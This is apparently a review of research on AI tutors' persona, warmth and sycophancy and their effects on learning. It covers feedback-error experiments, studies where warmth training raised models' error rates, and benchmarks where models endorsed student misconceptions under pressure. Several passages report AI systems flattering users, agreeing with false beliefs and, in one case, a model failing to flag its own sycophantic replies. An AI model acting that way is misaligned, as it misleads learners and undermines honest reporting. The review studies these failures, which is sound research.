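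Feedback that contains an error could still help a learner if, for example, it sets out the right method and has a mistake only in the last line. The repeated test questions also make it hard to know whether learners could have applied what they learned to a new problem.

The result for the group that saw errors in half the replies is more relevant to real tutors, which are wrong only some of the time. A learner who finds a mistake in every reply can simply check everything. If only half the replies contain mistakes, she has to judge each one separately, which is hard for a beginner. This might be why the group did not improve significantly, but the researchers may also have missed a real improvement because each of the four groups had only about 63 people.

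It is unclear whether learners found the wrong feedback useful, because the researchers' published summary contradicts itself. The researchers first report that learners who received constant errors found their feedback more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but later report that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased.

The results of the two experiments are compatible if the harm from an error depends mostly on whether the learner notices it. Li's learners saw some errors in a subject that was new to many of them, and mostly failed to report them. Steinbach's learners saw errors in every reply, but in mathematics problems they could try to solve themselves. A modern LLM tutor is usually right, so its errors are likely to be more like those in Li's experiment than those in Steinbach's.

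### Being told you are right

Some errors are especially hard to notice because learners welcome them. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) examined an AI grader in an introductory computing course. Students described in plain English what a piece of Python code did, and the grader marked each description right or wrong. The students then answered a second set of slightly modified problems, which showed what they had learned from the first.

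The grader marked some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. When it marked wrong answers right, students learned less, largely because they didn't notice the mistake. They could have checked their answers against the model answers and labelled diagram that were always on the screen. But many students skimmed or skipped this material once they had been marked right, and others seemed reluctant to admit that their answer was wrong.

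The results were less consistent when the grader marked right answers wrong. Learning suffered among students who took a survey but not among those who were interviewed. The interviewees had to explain their thinking as they read the feedback, and the researchers suspect that this extra thought protected them. This fits Steinbach's explanation, because being marked wrong gives a student something to puzzle over.

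Stronger students were worse than weaker ones at detecting when the grader had marked a wrong answer right, and their learning suffered more, possibly because they were more confident in their answers. In the statistics lesson, however, the learners who knew least were harmed most. The results may differ because knowledge helps a student catch a claim that conflicts with what she knows, while confidence makes it easier for her to believe a grader that marks her own mistake right.

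The harm may also outlast the inaccurate feedback. Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who had received inaccurate feedback did not start learning right away when the feedback became accurate.

A sycophantic chatbot systematically marks wrong answers right, which a grader does only by accident. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects novices. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two faulty programs, one that predicted income and one that predicted wine quality. Each program had four planted mistakes, such as failing to shuffle the data before splitting it into training and test sets.

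Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot on one program and a less sycophantic one on the other, for 10 to 15 minutes each. A separate model first identified what the student misunderstood and passed this to the chatbot in use. Only the highly sycophantic chatbot had instructions to go along with the misunderstanding. The other tended to correct it.

Before and after using each chatbot, students rated 12 statements about the task on a scale from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their confidence shifted significantly towards the truth with the corrective chatbot, including on statements they had got wrong at the start, but not with the sycophantic one. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on beliefs that were already correct.

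However, the number of statements on which students leaned the right way did not differ significantly between the chatbots. A student who moved from −80 to −20 on a true statement became less wrong but still believed it was false. The experiment therefore showed a clear difference in how firmly students held their beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that the sycophantic chatbot left them with more false beliefs.

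The difference in performance was larger. On average, students with the corrective chatbot achieved 49% of the possible improvement in their program, while students with the sycophantic one achieved 5%, which was not significantly different from no improvement. Students relied on the two chatbots about equally often but spent much more of their time following bad advice from the sycophantic one. One student, who spent several exchanges trying to get irrelevant code to run, explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

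Most of the 24 students (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. When the researchers asked what differed between the chatbots, 12 students had noticed no difference, five mentioned something else, such as the formatting or the depth of explanation, and seven described the agreeableness or something close to it. Some students saw that the replies differed but attributed this to how they had asked their questions.

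Students also did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment. They did notice some of the consequences, since they thought the corrective chatbot offered more alternatives and that their program had improved more with it. One student rated the corrective chatbot unreliable because it had contradicted a mistaken belief the student still held. On a trust questionnaire, that low rating would have counted against the chatbot, even though the chatbot was right.

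The sample was only 24 students, all aged 20 to 23 and from one university. Comparing each student with herself made the experiment more sensitive, and Bo and colleagues had calculated that 24 people could reveal a medium-sized effect. But a sample this size can easily miss a small effect, so the similar ratings do not establish that students found the chatbots equally reliable. Individual results also varied enormously, so the averages of 49% and 5% are rough estimates.

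The procedure probably also enlarged the effect. The researchers had students write down their theories about what was wrong with the code and encouraged them to start from these. In pilot sessions, the two chatbots had behaved much alike when students simply asked what was wrong. A student who asks open questions may therefore be harmed less by a sycophantic tutor than these students were. Benchmarks that test sycophancy with single questions are also limited, because how people usually ask questions affects how much sycophancy they encounter.

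A warm persona does not explain the results of Bo and colleagues, because the corrective chatbot was friendly too. They varied whether the chatbot agreed with the learner, and the sycophantic chatbot also gave less accurate answers to questions that contained a misconception. In their printed example, the corrective chatbot responds to a mistaken idea with "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". A tutor can therefore encourage and correct a student in the same sentence, although this experiment did not test whether the encouragement helped.

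### The fluent lecturer

None of the experiments with wrong feedback varied the tutor's manner. A group of older experiments varied the manner of a human lecturer on video, who said nothing false, and tested what students believed about their own learning.

Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, showed students one of two short videos of an instructor explaining a scientific concept. In one, the instructor stood upright, made eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and read the same material haltingly from notes. Students who saw the fluent version predicted that they would remember significantly more, and they rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective. On the test, they did not remember significantly more than students who saw the halting version.

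Eye contact, posture and smooth speech are social cues, so this is direct evidence that a teacher's manner can give students a false impression of how much they have learned. This probably happens because students judge their learning partly by how easy the lesson felt. They may think they could repeat an explanation because it was easy to follow, even if they couldn't.

In a second experiment, Carpenter and colleagues let students study a written script after watching the video. Those who had seen the fluent instructor did not spend significantly less time on it. So the experiments give no clear evidence that a polished manner leads students to stop studying too early, which is how overconfidence would be most likely to harm them.

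Fluent instructors do not always make students more confident in their learning. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors, Confidence in Learning, and Actual Learning* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) used a 22-minute lecture. Students rated the fluent instructor more highly, but overall they did not predict significantly better scores for themselves. In one of the three experiments, students who said they had based their confidence on the instructor were more likely to be overconfident if the instructor was fluent. *Instructor Fluency Leads to Higher Confidence in Learning, But Not Better Learning* (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) did find higher confidence, without better learning.

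These results may not apply to LLM tutors, because text has no posture or eye contact and a conversation requires more of a student than a lecture does. A tutor that stops to ask for the next step may reveal a gap in understanding that would stay hidden during a video. The results could still be relevant, though, because LLM tutors almost always write smoothly, so students can't use smoothness to tell good explanations from bad ones.

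An experiment could combine the two approaches by having a tutor make the same errors in a warm manner with some learners and a neutral manner with others, then testing everyone later without the tutor. If each learner met one error, and warmth raised the share who believed it from 70% to 80%, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using several errors per learner would reduce that number, but 24 students would still be far too few.

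### False impressions of having learned

Students can misjudge how much they have learned even when nobody manipulates the teacher's manner. *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same material in college physics. Some classes listened to polished lectures, while others worked on problems in groups with help from the instructor. The students who worked on problems scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test but felt they had learned less.

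This experiment varied the teaching method, not the teacher's persona. Students in the active classes seem to have taken their struggle as a sign that they weren't learning. If the same happens with chatbots, students may underrate a tutor that asks questions, like Khanmigo, and overrate a chatbot that gives them a clear explanation.

Students do not always underrate a tutor that makes them work. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested several kinds of feedback on about 400 people. One was Socratic tutoring, in which a language model leads the learner through questions. The Socratic group rated their own learning 0.52 standard deviations (SD) higher than the groups that received only explanations did, and rated the feedback 0.34 SD more effective. Explanations raised people's ratings of their own learning by 0.33 SD compared with the correct answer alone.

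A conversation may feel like less of a struggle than a difficult problem does, because help arrives at every step. The learners may also have been right that they learned more, but their ratings alone can't show whether they did. Still, the finding suggests that interaction itself changes how much people feel they have learned, even if the tutor's name and tone stay the same.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), the source of the 17% drop in exam results that Qadir and Mumtaz cite, compared students' impressions with their results more directly. In this large classroom experiment, some high-school students practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, while others used a version that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answer.

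Students who practised with the ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam than students who practised without AI, but they did not report learning less. Students with the hint-giving version did about as well on the exam as those without AI, but believed they had done better. The safeguards prevented most of the harm to learning, but students still misjudged how much they had learned. A school that compared the tools by asking students would have missed the harm from the ordinary chatbot and credited the hint-giving version with a gain it did not produce.

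## What a warm persona does to a model's accuracy

Training an LLM tutor to sound kinder may also change its answers. The model produces each reply from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine both its tone and its facts, and the training changes those weights. Herman the Bug's developers, by contrast, could have added a smile or a longer celebration without changing what he taught about leaves, because his explanations were recorded.

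In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) expected warmth training to make a model's answers worse because people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. Warm wording and a reluctance to contradict should therefore appear together in the human writing that models learn from, so training a model to produce more of one might also produce more of the other.

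*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a tentative account of what might happen inside the model. Researchers can represent a trait such as warmth as a direction in a model's internal activity. If the direction for warmth overlaps with the direction for complying with requests, pushing the model towards one also pushes it towards the other. The overlap varied widely among the four models tested, though, and the account concerns unsafe requests rather than students' wrong answers. The paper's training method made models both warmer and safer, so a model can become warmer without complying more with unsafe requests.

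### Training five models to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated to a public collection. They filtered out unsuitable material, sorted the rest into types such as factual questions, coding and advice, and sampled equally from each type. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies.

GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to be warmer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), a preprint of the same study, includes the instructions. GPT-4o had to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", offering reassurance, validating feelings and using the word "we". It also had to keep every fact and leave code and equations unchanged. The researchers checked this by comparing 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals.

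The researchers trained five models from 2024 on the warm replies: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. The models' warmth rose quickly during the first two passes through the replies and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

Both versions of each model then answered questions from four sets:

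- general knowledge (TriviaQA, 500 questions)
- questions that invite a common misconception (TruthfulQA, 500)
- conspiracy theories and other disinformation (125)
- medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were asking about a relative (MedQA, 500)

GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marking by hand. Some wrong answers were very friendly. When asked which war with no American involvement had killed the most people, the warm version of GPT-4o said it was touched that the user felt comfortable sharing, and named the Second World War. It then said that the United States had played a significant role in that war.

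The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the question set. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, the average rise was 7.43 points.

The researchers also added a sentence or two to the questions to see whether the user's situation mattered. When the user expressed sadness, for example by saying they felt down about everything, the accuracy gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. It narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

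When the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. Only part of this gap is extra agreement with the user, because the warm models also made more errors when the user stated no belief. The preprint's estimates imply that about 7.6 of the 11 points would have occurred without the stated belief, and that the belief added about 3.4.

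### How 10 to 30 points fits with an average of 7.43

The study's abstract gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. Ibrahim and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the range, but it may come from the preprint's detailed results, which show how much accuracy fell for each model in each situation, averaged over the question sets. The table gives some of these falls in percentage points.

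| Model | Question alone | With a false belief | With sadness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

Accuracy fell by 10 points or more in about a third of the combinations of model and situation, with a largest fall of 27.5 points. The range in the abstract therefore seems to describe the worst combinations, while the average of 7.43 points covers all five models answering plain questions.

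The finding about sadness also doesn't hold for every model in the table. Sadness widened the gap for Qwen-32b and both Llama models but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, so a discouraged student would not have got worse answers from every warm model.

GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five models, and warmth training mostly lowered its accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points. That is still a large change for a model that makes few mistakes. On plain questions, its errors rose by about half, from about 8 in 100 to about 12.

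### Was it the warmth?

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested several explanations for the errors other than warmth. The warm models wrote shorter replies (734 characters on average, compared with 877), and shorter replies were slightly more likely to be wrong. Adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

General damage to the models doesn't explain the errors either. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. A company that ran only these tests before releasing a friendly tutor would probably have found nothing wrong.

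The most informative control was "cold" training, in which the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be concise and emotionally neutral. Errors rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13, depending on the model and situation, so training on these conversations was not enough to cause the loss of accuracy seen with warm training. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth, and a habit of giving direct answers might improve accuracy by itself.

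A school can easily give its chatbot a warm persona by prompting the model to be warm instead of retraining it. Prompting had smaller and less consistent effects on accuracy than retraining. In the preprint, a warm prompt lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy by about 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief, but it raised Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions by more than 4 points.

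Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, attribute most of the accuracy loss to the training conversations themselves. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three small models on them, with the replies either left unchanged or made warmer. Training on the unchanged replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warmer ones. On the misconception questions, for instance, their Llama model's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% in both cases. They argue that long chats are a poor match for short factual tests, so a model trained on them gets worse at answering such questions.

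That is hard to reconcile with the cold training, which used the same kind of conversation and did little harm. Model size may explain the difference. Shi and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion weights, on nearly ten times as many conversations, while Ibrahim and colleagues gave cold training only to their larger models. The one small Llama in the warmth study had no cold version, so its errors are the hardest to attribute to warmth.

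Shi and colleagues also found that warmth did some harm in a second experiment. They built a training set to match their tests and wrote two versions of the replies, one warm throughout and one with a tone that suited the task: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was seeking agreement, and warm for emotional support. This time the warm replies did almost no harm on the misconception questions. But one test measured honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. With warm replies throughout, scores on that test fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. All three models scored higher when the tone suited the task. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that being warm about everything makes a model less honest.

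The two studies also have conflicting results for emotional users. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to their questions, honesty scores went up in every model they tested, although medical reasoning usually got worse. Whether a student's distress makes a tutor less truthful seems to depend on the model and the kind of question.

### Newer models

Neither study retrained a current frontier model to be warmer, so it is unknown whether the 7.43-point rise would recur. Better evidence exists on whether newer models still give in to users. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A simulated user pressed for a preferred answer over five messages by repeating requests, citing personal experience or pushing back. A separate model judged whether the replies stuck to the evidence and whether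 they acknowledged the feelings the user had expressed.

With an ordinary prompt, models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the 390 conversations designed to test for sycophancy. GPT-6-Astra was near the bottom of that range at 27%. The researchers chose scenarios partly for their difficulty, so these rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour. About two-thirds of the failures were minor. However, 94% of all failures came after the model's first reply, so single-question tests like those in the warmth study would miss most of them.

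A prompt that told the models to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy from 27% to 3%. It also made the model colder. In 110 conversations designed to test its response to feelings, it ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared 15% of the time, up from 1%. Another prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, reduced sycophancy to 8% without making the model colder. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result shows that a recent model can acknowledge a user's feelings without conceding the point.

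Most of the 13 models tested in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) were less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none. But nine of the 13 were more sycophantic when the character was more agreeable. A tutor's designer should therefore worry more about which persona to choose than about whether to have one.

### When a student suggests an answer

Students often bring a tutor a half-formed answer and ask whether it is right. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, simulated this with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and five OpenAI models. Each question appeared by itself, with a suggested answer ("Is it distance decay?"), or with two options the student was considering. Some suggestions were right and others wrong.

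The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, answered 68% of the questions correctly when the student suggested nothing. Its accuracy rose by up to 15 points, to about 83%, when the student mentioned the right answer, and fell by up to 15 points, to about 53%, when the student mentioned only wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the gap between those two cases was about 8 points.

Arvin also checked whether the models were switching to the student's answer or just changing answers at random. GPT-4.1-nano switched to an option the student had mentioned 19% of the time and to some other option 3% of the time. On one question, it gave the correct answer, B, a 64% probability when the student suggested no answer. When the student asked about C, the probability of C rose from 21% to 99%.

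The students who most need correcting are therefore the least likely to get it. Arvin notes that OpenAI sometimes gave free ChatGPT users its smaller models, which could make this worse for students who can't pay. GPT-4.1 was swayed more than the older GPT-4o, so newer models were not always better.

The models had to reply with a single letter, so they had no room to work through the problem. A tutor that worked through it first might be less easily swayed. A plain question was enough to change the models' answers, even though the prompts contained no praise, sympathy or persona. Removing a tutor's warm manner would therefore not by itself stop it from agreeing with mistakes.

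### Pressure to agree

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tests how AI tutors respond when a student argues back. Its test, EduFrameTrap, contains 360 misconceptions, 60 each from mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. In each conversation, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student presses the tutor to agree. Only the tutor's next reply, which ends the conversation, is scored.

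The student applies one of three kinds of pressure: jargon from a more advanced part of the subject (a beginner in mechanics might cite relativity to defend a mistake), authority ("my notes say I'm right"), or an appeal to feelings ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"). The student also sounds tentative, neutral or sure, which makes nine versions of each misconception.

Kasneci and Kasneci tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, on 252 of the misconceptions. Each model endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of conversations, but under different kinds of pressure.

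| Pressure | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings | 18.1% | 8.9% |

GPT-5.2 gave in to appeals to feelings in 29% of the economics conversations, while Claude gave in to jargon in 30% of the chemistry ones. A single score would have hidden these differences. More assertive students did not generally get more agreement. Claude, for example, gave in to jargon most often when the student was tentative (27% of the time).

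These percentages depend heavily on who judged the replies. The two tutors were also the judges, and Claude flagged 634 of the 4,529 replies as sycophantic while GPT-5.2 flagged 120. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies. Kasneci and Kasneci read the 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and labelled 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked a sample of the replies on which the judges agreed, and changed 10 of 98 from acceptable to sycophantic. If that sample is typical, the true rate by their standard is nearer 23% than 14%.

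Kasneci and Kasneci set out three objections to their own standard. One is that a tutor that gives in is a poor product, not an unsafe one, and that existing accuracy tests already cover the problem. They reply that students trust tutors and rarely check them, so a tutor that gives in whenever a student pushes back could leave lasting misconceptions even though no single reply looks dangerous. This is a reasonable case for testing the behaviour, whether or not it counts as a safety problem.

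Another objection is that tutors should sometimes defer to how a class is taught. If a teacher uses unusual notation, a chatbot that insists on its own will confuse the class. The remaining objection is that softened correction can be good teaching, because blunt feedback discourages some learners and can make them do worse. In support of this, beginners in the chemistry experiment by McLaren and colleagues learned more from a polite tutor.

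Kasneci and Kasneci accept both points and say they don't count tact or deference to course conventions as failure. A reply fails only if, after the student has pressed for agreement, it endorses or substantially blurs a misconception that the tutor should have corrected. Suppose a student insists that 6 ÷ ½ is 3 and begs not to be told she is wrong. A tutor could gently lead her to 12 by saying that many people read the question as half of six, then asking her to count the halves in six pizzas. Telling her that her answer makes sense in its own way would be just as gentle, but it would fail because she would still think the answer is 3.

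The distinction is clear in that example, but the judges' disagreements suggest that many real replies fall in between. A reply might praise the student's reasoning, concede that her notes could be using another definition, and put the correction in the last sentence. Whether that counts as good teaching depends on whether she takes in the correction, and only testing her could show that.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

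In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, to improve its default personality. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback, and that the replies had become overly supportive but insincere.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that the conflict between warmth and accuracy already affects real products. It is weaker evidence than their experiment, because OpenAI was not testing warmth by itself and nobody outside the company could compare the versions under controlled conditions. OpenAI also blamed its use of people's approval in training, which Ibrahim and colleagues did not use when they trained models on warm replies. The two causes may be related, since Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who rate replies during training may reward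 warmth over correctness.

A tutor trained on students' ratings would have the same problem. Students may rate a chatbot lower for correcting them, as one student did in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, and training on such ratings would teach the tutor to leave mistakes uncorrected.

### Counting humanlike cues

Developers and schools can't judge a model's default persona from a few conversations, so some researchers have begun to count humanlike cues in large numbers of replies. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) gave 376,000 questions from Reddit to three open-weight models, which anyone can download. They then used another model to check about 1.1 million replies for nine cues, including claims of a personal history, expressions of desire, empathy, and validation of the user's feelings.

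No cue appeared in more than about 15% of replies. Nearly all the cues that appeared were empathy, validation or emotion, and claims to have a past or a relationship with the user were rare. Gemma was the most validating model, and Llama was generally the most restrained. Two people checked 150 replies and usually agreed with the automatic labels for these cues, but they disputed about one in seven validation labels.

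These models were told to answer questions directly, on topics such as social life, careers and health. A tutor told to be encouraging would probably use more cues. The method could still help a school compare two tutors, or notice that an update had made one more effusive. It can't show whether the answers got worse, because Pawar and colleagues counted cues without checking facts.

### From a model's errors to a learner's beliefs

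These tests all measured models and involved no learners. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge they have not shown that a tutor's failures on EduFrameTrap leave students with lasting misconceptions or false confidence.

The number of false answers a learner accepts depends on how many the tutor gives and what share of them she believes. Suppose a student asks 100 questions and states a false belief with each one. At the rates in the warmth preprint, the original GPT-4o would give her about 11 wrong answers and the warm version about 17. If she failed to notice 85% of these errors, in line with the low rate of error reports in the statistics lesson by Li and colleagues, she would accept about 9 wrong answers from the original and 15 from the warm version.

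That calculation assumes she is equally vigilant with both. If the friendlier manner also led her to miss 95% of the errors, she would accept between 16 and 17 errors. If it seemed insincere and made her more vigilant, she might accept fewer than 15. The experiments on trust mostly kept the agent's answers the same and varied its manner, while the warmth studies measured the answers but not whether people believed them. An experiment could measure both effects at once by giving learners the original and warm versions of the same model and testing the learners a week later.

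## Classroom trials, usage records and surveys

Students found ways to get answers out of teaching software long before it could hold a conversation. The best records come from the Cognitive Tutors, which pupils over-relied on even though the software had almost no persona. More recent trials and surveys cover LLM tutors in real courses, but few of them can separate the effect of a tutor's manner from the effects of its other features.

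### Gaming the system

Some pupils hurried through the hints to get to the answer. Others typed in one number after another until the software accepted one. Researchers call both habits "gaming the system", and they call the first "help abuse".

Ryan Baker and colleagues observed middle-school pupils for their 2004 paper *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*. Pupils avoided work in several ways, such as chatting with classmates, but gaming the system was by far the most strongly associated with poor learning. How often pupils gamed the system was about as closely related to their final test scores as their prior knowledge was.

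Observers can't watch every pupil all the time, so Baker and colleagues also trained a program to detect gaming from patterns of speed, errors and hint requests in the software's logs. They used the observers' records as the standard. Some pupils gamed the system and still did well on the test, possibly because they mostly did it on steps they already knew.

Benjamin Shih, Kenneth Koedinger and Richard Scheines argued in 2008 that a pupil who asks for the final hint, which gives the answer, can treat it as a worked example and try to understand it rather than use it to avoid work. Counting hint requests wouldn't distinguish between these uses. The researchers did so using the time pupils spent on a step, and their measure predicted learning.

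Baker's team later used a persona to discourage gaming in *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2006). An animated dog called Scooter showed displeasure when a pupil gamed the system and gave the pupil extra exercises on the skipped material. Pupils with Scooter gamed the system less, and those who received many extra exercises learned considerably more than gaming pupils usually did. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of Scooter's displeasure from that of the exercises.

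### Practising with a chatbot that gives answers

A student using an ordinary chatbot can ask for the answer without clicking through hints. The experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students misjudged how much they had learned, also shows how misleading practice scores can be when students can do this. According to Tech & Learning, it involved nearly a thousand Turkish students in grades 9 to 11 during the 2023–24 school year. After a lesson from their teacher, the students practised with plain GPT-4, with the hint-giving version, or without AI.

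KQED reports that students with plain GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more. Neither gain carried over to the exam, where the plain GPT-4 group had the 17% drop already mentioned.

These percentages are relative to the group without AI. If that group had solved 30 of every 100 practice problems, the plain GPT-4 group would have solved about 44 and the hint-giving group about 68. If the students without AI had then scored 30 on the exam, the plain GPT-4 group would have scored about 25. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both chatbots had worked.

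The researchers attribute the result to students using the plain chatbot as a crutch, since they often just asked it for the answer. This resembles help abuse in the Cognitive Tutors. The two chatbots differed in the help they gave, and neither was designed to be friendlier, so the trial is evidence about giving answers, not about warmth.

### Reading with a chatbot

Constant access to an AI tutor does not always harm learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory studied an economics textbook for 25 minutes. One group had only the text, another could also use a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third could use the tutor only after reading for 10 minutes. All then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and earned money for correct answers.

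In Fischer and colleagues' study, students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Students who had to read before using the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had expected this second group to do best. The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so it is weak evidence that making students wait is harmful, but it does not support the idea that students need to be kept away from the tutor at first.

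The usage records help explain why. Students who could use the tutor from the start still read for nearly six minutes on average before asking it anything, and then used it more as the session went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they had access.

These students also had less to gain from shortcuts than those in the Turkish trial. They were reading a chapter, so they had no answers to copy, and they knew they would soon take a paid test without the tutor. They might behave differently at home with an assignment due. Fischer and colleagues found signs that the tutor helped mainly students who reported little procrastination or need for distraction, but they describe these results as only suggestive.

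Both tutor groups were about 0.2 SD more confident about their test scores than the text-only group. Among students who had the tutor throughout, confidence rose less than scores did, so they were, if anything, slightly underconfident. Students who had to wait for the tutor gained about as much confidence, but their scores did not rise significantly. They were also the only group that enjoyed preparing significantly more than the text-only group did. Enjoyment and confidence therefore did not indicate which way of using the tutor worked better.

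### An AI tutor with a human editor

The most favourable classroom result comes from an AI tutor whose messages all needed a person's approval. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools, who worked on the mathematics website Eedi. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the site gave either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person working alone or LearnLM, a model that Google had trained for teaching, supervised by a human tutor who could edit or replace any message.

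| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any follow-up question right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the trial's closest measure of transfer. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two may have been equally good. The LearnLM team estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better.

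The human tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages without changes. When they reviewed their edits after the trial, they found only five factual errors. This is reassuring about the model's accuracy, but pupils would have seen almost no wrong answers even without the editing, so the trial can't show whether they would have noticed a mistake.

The tutors' edits are a rare record of what experienced teachers dislike about an AI tutor's persona. Of these edits, 19.5% changed the persona or tone, which affected roughly one message in 20. Tutors added personal touches, and one said she liked to greet a returning pupil as someone she knew. Another thought LearnLM's emojis seemed "a bit fake" and that pupils noticed. The largest share of edits (44.3%) changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. The edits were not randomly assigned, so it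 is unknown whether they helped pupils learn more.

### The Maryland trial

The largest of the university trials had the worst result. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would add a "virtual study assistant" to their course website. The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on readings and other materials the instructor had selected. By default it answered questions directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards the answer.

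Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections where students had the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Students with the assistant also viewed fewer course web pages (−0.37 SD), were active on fewer days (−0.51 SD), and took part less in online activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes (−0.90 SD). Their homework scores were no better and may have been worse.

The estimated fall in grades was smaller when the researchers included courses that were only similar. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, gives the estimate as 0.29 SD and reports that it was not significant at the usual 0.05 level. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university. That difference is a serious concern if it is real, but it could be due to chance, because the researchers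 made several comparisons and found little evidence of differences between other groups.

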